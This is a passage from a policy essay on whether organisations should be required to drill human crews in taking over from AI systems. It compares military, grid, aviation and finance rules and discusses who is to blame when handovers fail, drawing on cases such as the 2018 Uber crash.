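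The demonstration happens once per system, so it proves little about a crew that joins five years later. The deputy secretary can waive it in cases of urgent military need. It also doesn't apply to operator-supervised weapons that defend bases or crewed vehicles against sudden or massed attacks, because these weapons have to react faster than people can. A Patriot battery guarding an airfield against missiles would probably qualify for that exemption, even though the 2003 shootdowns are among the best arguments for making crews demonstrate their readiness. For exempt weapons, the main protection left is the duty to certify training, but the Army had also trained its crews before those shootdowns.

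When a software change creates a new operating state for a weapon, the Department of Defense can require more testing of how the weapon behaves in that state. This less noticed provision would be worth copying for people, with a rule that a crew must rehearse whenever a row is added to the authority table.

The White House's *National Security Presidential Memorandum/NSPM-11* (2026) ordered an update to the directive within 90 days, or by early September, and a review every year after that. The update was still pending on 24 July, when Just Security published *The Pentagon's Autonomous Weapons Definitions Don't Need an Overhaul*. The memorandum also requires agencies to ensure, by contract or otherwise, that no company can disable or materially alter a military AI system without the government's knowledge and approval. This requirement protects commanders from a supplier switching off their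 AI, but does not prepare them for the AI failing by itself.

A Senate panel has proposed rules that would go further, though they again apply to the equipment. According to Arms Control Today's *U.S. Senate Panel Approves AI, Autonomous Weapons Rules*, the proposal would require methods for people to intervene, adequate monitoring data, and fail-safes that enable manual control.

Projects can also fail to follow the rules. In October 2026 the Government Accountability Office (GAO), which audits federal agencies for Congress, published a survey of officials on ten military AI projects. KJZZ's *The Pentagon's guidelines for "responsible AI" aren't always followed, report shows* (2026) reports that four said their project's requirements didn't align with the department's principles for responsible AI, and three didn't know whether anyone would monitor the system continuously after deployment.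 The office that teaches the principles had filled three of its ten posts. The survey covered only ten of more than 300 projects, some of them at an early stage, and the principles come from a memo, which is weaker than a directive. Still, monitoring is much easier to arrange than a realistic drill, so where officials are unsure about monitoring, drills may be even less certain.

### Older fields that require practice

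NERC's standards require each reliability coordinator, which oversees the grid across a wide area, to run two restoration drills a year, in which participants practise restarting the grid after a blackout. Coordinators must invite each grid operator in their restoration plan to take part at least once every two years. The operators' own staff must have restoration training every year.

Another NERC standard, EOP-008-2, is a better model for AI handovers. Every year, grid operators have to simulate the loss of their main control centre, record how long the transition to backup takes, and run on the backup for at least two hours. Replacing "control centre" with "AI" would make a reasonable first draft of a handover rule. Under the current standard, a company could pass the test by running an identical copy of its AI at the backup site, without its operators ever rerouting anything by hand.

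The FAA requires airline captains to pass a proficiency check every year, with another check or simulator course in between. Every two years, airline pilots must also use a simulator to practise flying by hand with unreliable airspeed readings and recovering from a full stall. The Air France 447 crew faced both problems within a minute. This requirement is the most specific in the three fields because it names the situations in which automation is likely to disengage. But as in Casner and colleagues' experiment, pilots who know the syllabus may be prepared for these events only as they are drilled.

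DORA requires financial firms to test their continuity plans at least once a year, and again after substantial changes to systems that support critical functions. All but the smallest firms must include a switch to backup equipment in these tests. Some firms, selected by regulators, must also undergo a simulated attack by hired hackers at least every three years. These tests would catch a broken server, but they might well miss an AI that pays invoices twice, because the backup copy would do the same.

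Airlines and grid operators had simulators, licensed or certified staff, and a short list of well-understood emergencies long before anyone gave an AI authority. Most users of AI lack these advantages. Airline and grid drill schedules also suit equipment that changes slowly. A yearly drill is little use for an AI agent whose supplier replaces the model every two months, so rules for agents must base the timing of drills on changes to the agent as well as on time elapsed.

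### Four ways to require more

Lawmakers who want proof that handovers between people and AI work in practice can require organisations to run drills, achieve a specified result, disclose how their drills went, or pay when a handover goes wrong.

Mandated drills happen before anyone is hurt, and they protect practice time from budget cuts after a couple of good years. They take little staff time in a large organisation. If a control centre has five crews of four people and each crew spends two days a year in the simulator, that takes 40 working days out of about 4,400, or 0.9%. A simulator requirement would be absurd for a small firm with one AI agent and three clerks, where a tested way to stop the agent and pay the wages without it would be enough.

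An *outcome test* lets the organisation choose its method. If a rule requires a crew to relieve an overloaded line within eight minutes, one company might train its operators, and another might install batteries that give operators more time. This approach suits a technology that changes quickly, and it gives organisations a reason to design a good safe state as well as build a good crew.

Regulators can check a response-time limit without judging whether a company's training is good enough, but the result depends on when they measure. In California, AB 1777 and the motor vehicle department's accompanying rules require driverless-car companies to keep a phone line for emergency responders, answer it within 30 seconds, and direct their cars out of an area within two minutes when officials order it. Suppose a company receives 5,000 such calls a year and answers 31 of them late, which is how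 many calls San Francisco's dispatchers made during the December 2025 blackout. The company has met the limit on 99.4% of calls, but it may have answered every call late during one such blackout. The limit should apply separately to the worst hours, or the state should call the line during a simulated surge.

Outcome tests of a crew also run into small numbers, because people can't rehearse often enough for a clean record to prove much.

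*Disclosure* of drill results costs the state little and lets others act on them. A hospital could ask how long its grid operator takes to recover from losing its AI, and an insurer could set premiums accordingly. If METR is right that its staff made more careful estimates after seeing measurements, that is a weak reason to expect disclosure to help organisations too. The obvious danger is that companies will run easy drills to get good numbers. An attacker could also use published results to find the slowest control room. Confidential reports to a regulator would avoid some of these problems. US aviation has had a confidential reporting system since the 1970s. People report their own mistakes to NASA, and the FAA generally waives penalties for inadvertent violations.

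Liability lets the organisation that knows its own work best decide how much to rehearse. If it has to pay for the harm, it has a reason to rehearse exactly as much as is worthwhile, and no official has to write a scenario. The law is moving this way for products. The EU's revised Product Liability Directive, which covers software including AI, applies to products placed on the market after 9 December 2026.

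Knight Capital's experience is evidence against relying on liability alone. The firm bore its own trading losses, about as strong a financial incentive as a firm can face, yet after its smaller loss in 2011 it fixed little more than the fault that caused it. Liability deters people who know they are running a risk. If teams that never practise overrate their readiness, or have no evidence about it, the threat of a lawsuit won't make their estimate more accurate. Liability is still worth having because it compensates victims and applies to the many organisations that no drill rule will cover.

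The best choice depends mainly on whether the service can stop safely. If it can't, as with a grid or an ambulance dispatch centre, there is a strong case for requiring drills and sending the recorded times to the regulator. If it can, an outcome test of the stop and the fallback is cheaper and nearly as good. There is little direct evidence for this division, since nobody has compared the four approaches on handovers from AI.

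### Whether drills become paperwork

Managers who have to hold a drill by 31 December will hold one, but they may choose the easiest scenario, announce the date in advance, and file a form that records a success. This could be worse than no drill, because the form makes everyone more confident. The US Army made this mistake with its Patriot drills. The GAO's findings suggest that people often pay only partial attention to official guidance, even when lives are at stake.

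The objection holds for rules that only require a certain number of drills, but it is weaker against rules that specify what a drill must measure, as EOP-008-2 does with the transition time. A rule for the control room might read: "Twice a year, and after each major change to the AI, every crew takes over rerouting in a scenario chosen by someone outside its management. The company records the crew's first attempt, including the time until line loads are safe, and keeps the simulator's log for five years."

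The penalties in a rule matter as much as its wording. If a company is fined when a crew fails a drill, it will make sure that no crew fails, and the drill will teach nothing. A better rule penalizes companies for skipping drills or falsifying records, and sets a deadline for repeating the drill after an honest failure. The regulator can then treat five years without a failed drill as a reason to visit the company.

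Drill requirements will still produce some paperwork, but even a dull drill may reveal that an operator's password has expired. An inspector can also check a drill log against the simulator much more easily than they can verify a manager's statement that staff are "competent". This argument for drills fails if the regulator lacks people who can judge a scenario. The Pentagon's responsible AI office, with three of its ten posts filled, would not be able to judge one.

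### Who answers when authority arrives too late

All four approaches eventually face cases in which a person received authority too late to use it and somebody died. In *Moral Crumple Zones* (2019), the anthropologist Madeleine Clare Elish argues that the human operator nearest to an automated system tends to be blamed for events over which they had little control. She compares the operator to a car's crumple zone, which absorbs the force of a crash to protect the driver. The operator absorbs the blame, which protects the reputation of the technology and its makers. Air France 447 is one of Elish's examples.

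In March 2018, an Uber test car struck and killed Elaine Herzberg in Tempe, Arizona. According to the US National Transportation Safety Board, the car's software detected Herzberg 5.6 seconds before impact but kept changing how it classified her. It warned the safety driver, Rafaela Vasquez, 0.2 seconds before impact. Prosecutors found no basis for charging Uber, but Vasquez pleaded guilty to endangerment in 2023 and received three years' probation.

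The same case is the best objection to Elish. Vasquez's job was to watch the road, but the investigators found that Vasquez had been looking at a phone for much of the trip, and they named this as the probable cause. An attentive driver would not have needed the warning. If operators can use "moral crumple zone" as a general excuse, they lose a reason to stay alert, and the people they could have protected are worse off.

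Some philosophers also doubt the wider claim that automation upsets our ways of assigning blame. Daniel Tigard argues in *There Is No Techno-Responsibility Gap* (2021) that the ways we already hold one another to account are flexible enough to cope. Tigard is responding to the idea that nobody is responsible, rather than to Elish's complaint that the wrong person is held responsible. But a defender of the courts could answer Elish similarly, because judges and investigators do divide responsibility. The safety board, for example, also criticised Uber for overseeing its drivers poorly and doing too little about their complacency.

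Some experimental evidence supports Elish's worry. Awad and colleagues (2020) gave people descriptions of crashes in cars that a human and a machine drove together. When both made mistakes, people blamed the human more. The descriptions were short, so this is evidence about first reactions, not about what a court would do with an investigator's report.

Both sides can be right about Tempe. Vasquez can be held responsible for not watching the road. The handover was still Uber's failure, because nobody could have used a warning that came 0.2 seconds before impact. Uber also chose to rely on one person's unbroken attention, despite decades of research showing how badly people sustain it.

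The time-budget test can distinguish these failures in other cases. In the control room example, a practised team needs 270 seconds from the alert until its action takes effect, and an unpractised team needs 450. If the AI raised the alert with 120 seconds left, no crew could have saved the line, so whoever set the trigger should be held responsible. With 300 seconds left, a practised crew would have succeeded. If this crew failed because it had never rehearsed, the managers who scheduled no rehearsals should be held responsible. If a practised crew had 500 seconds and still failed, it is fair to examine what the operators did.

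This applies the HAVEit rule, that responsibility should not exceed authority or ability, after the event. It depends on drill records. Without them, the company will claim that a competent crew would have coped, the operators will claim that no one could, and the court will have only hindsight to judge by. Organisations therefore have a selfish reason to record drill times honestly, although a record of slow takeovers that managers ignored would count heavily against them. Some lawyers will therefore advise against keeping records, so a legal duty to keep them has to be in place first.

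Under Britain's Automated Vehicles Act 2024, which is not yet fully in force, the person in the driver's seat generally can't be prosecuted for how the car drives while it is driving itself. If the car asks that person to take over, the protection lasts through a set transition period. Until that period ends, a company authorised by the government is responsible for the driving. The law assumes that the period is long enough for an ordinary driver to take over. Checking this requires measured takeover times for the slowest drivers as well as average ones. Nothing comparable protects an employee who has to take over an AI agent's unfinished work with ten minutes left to complete it.
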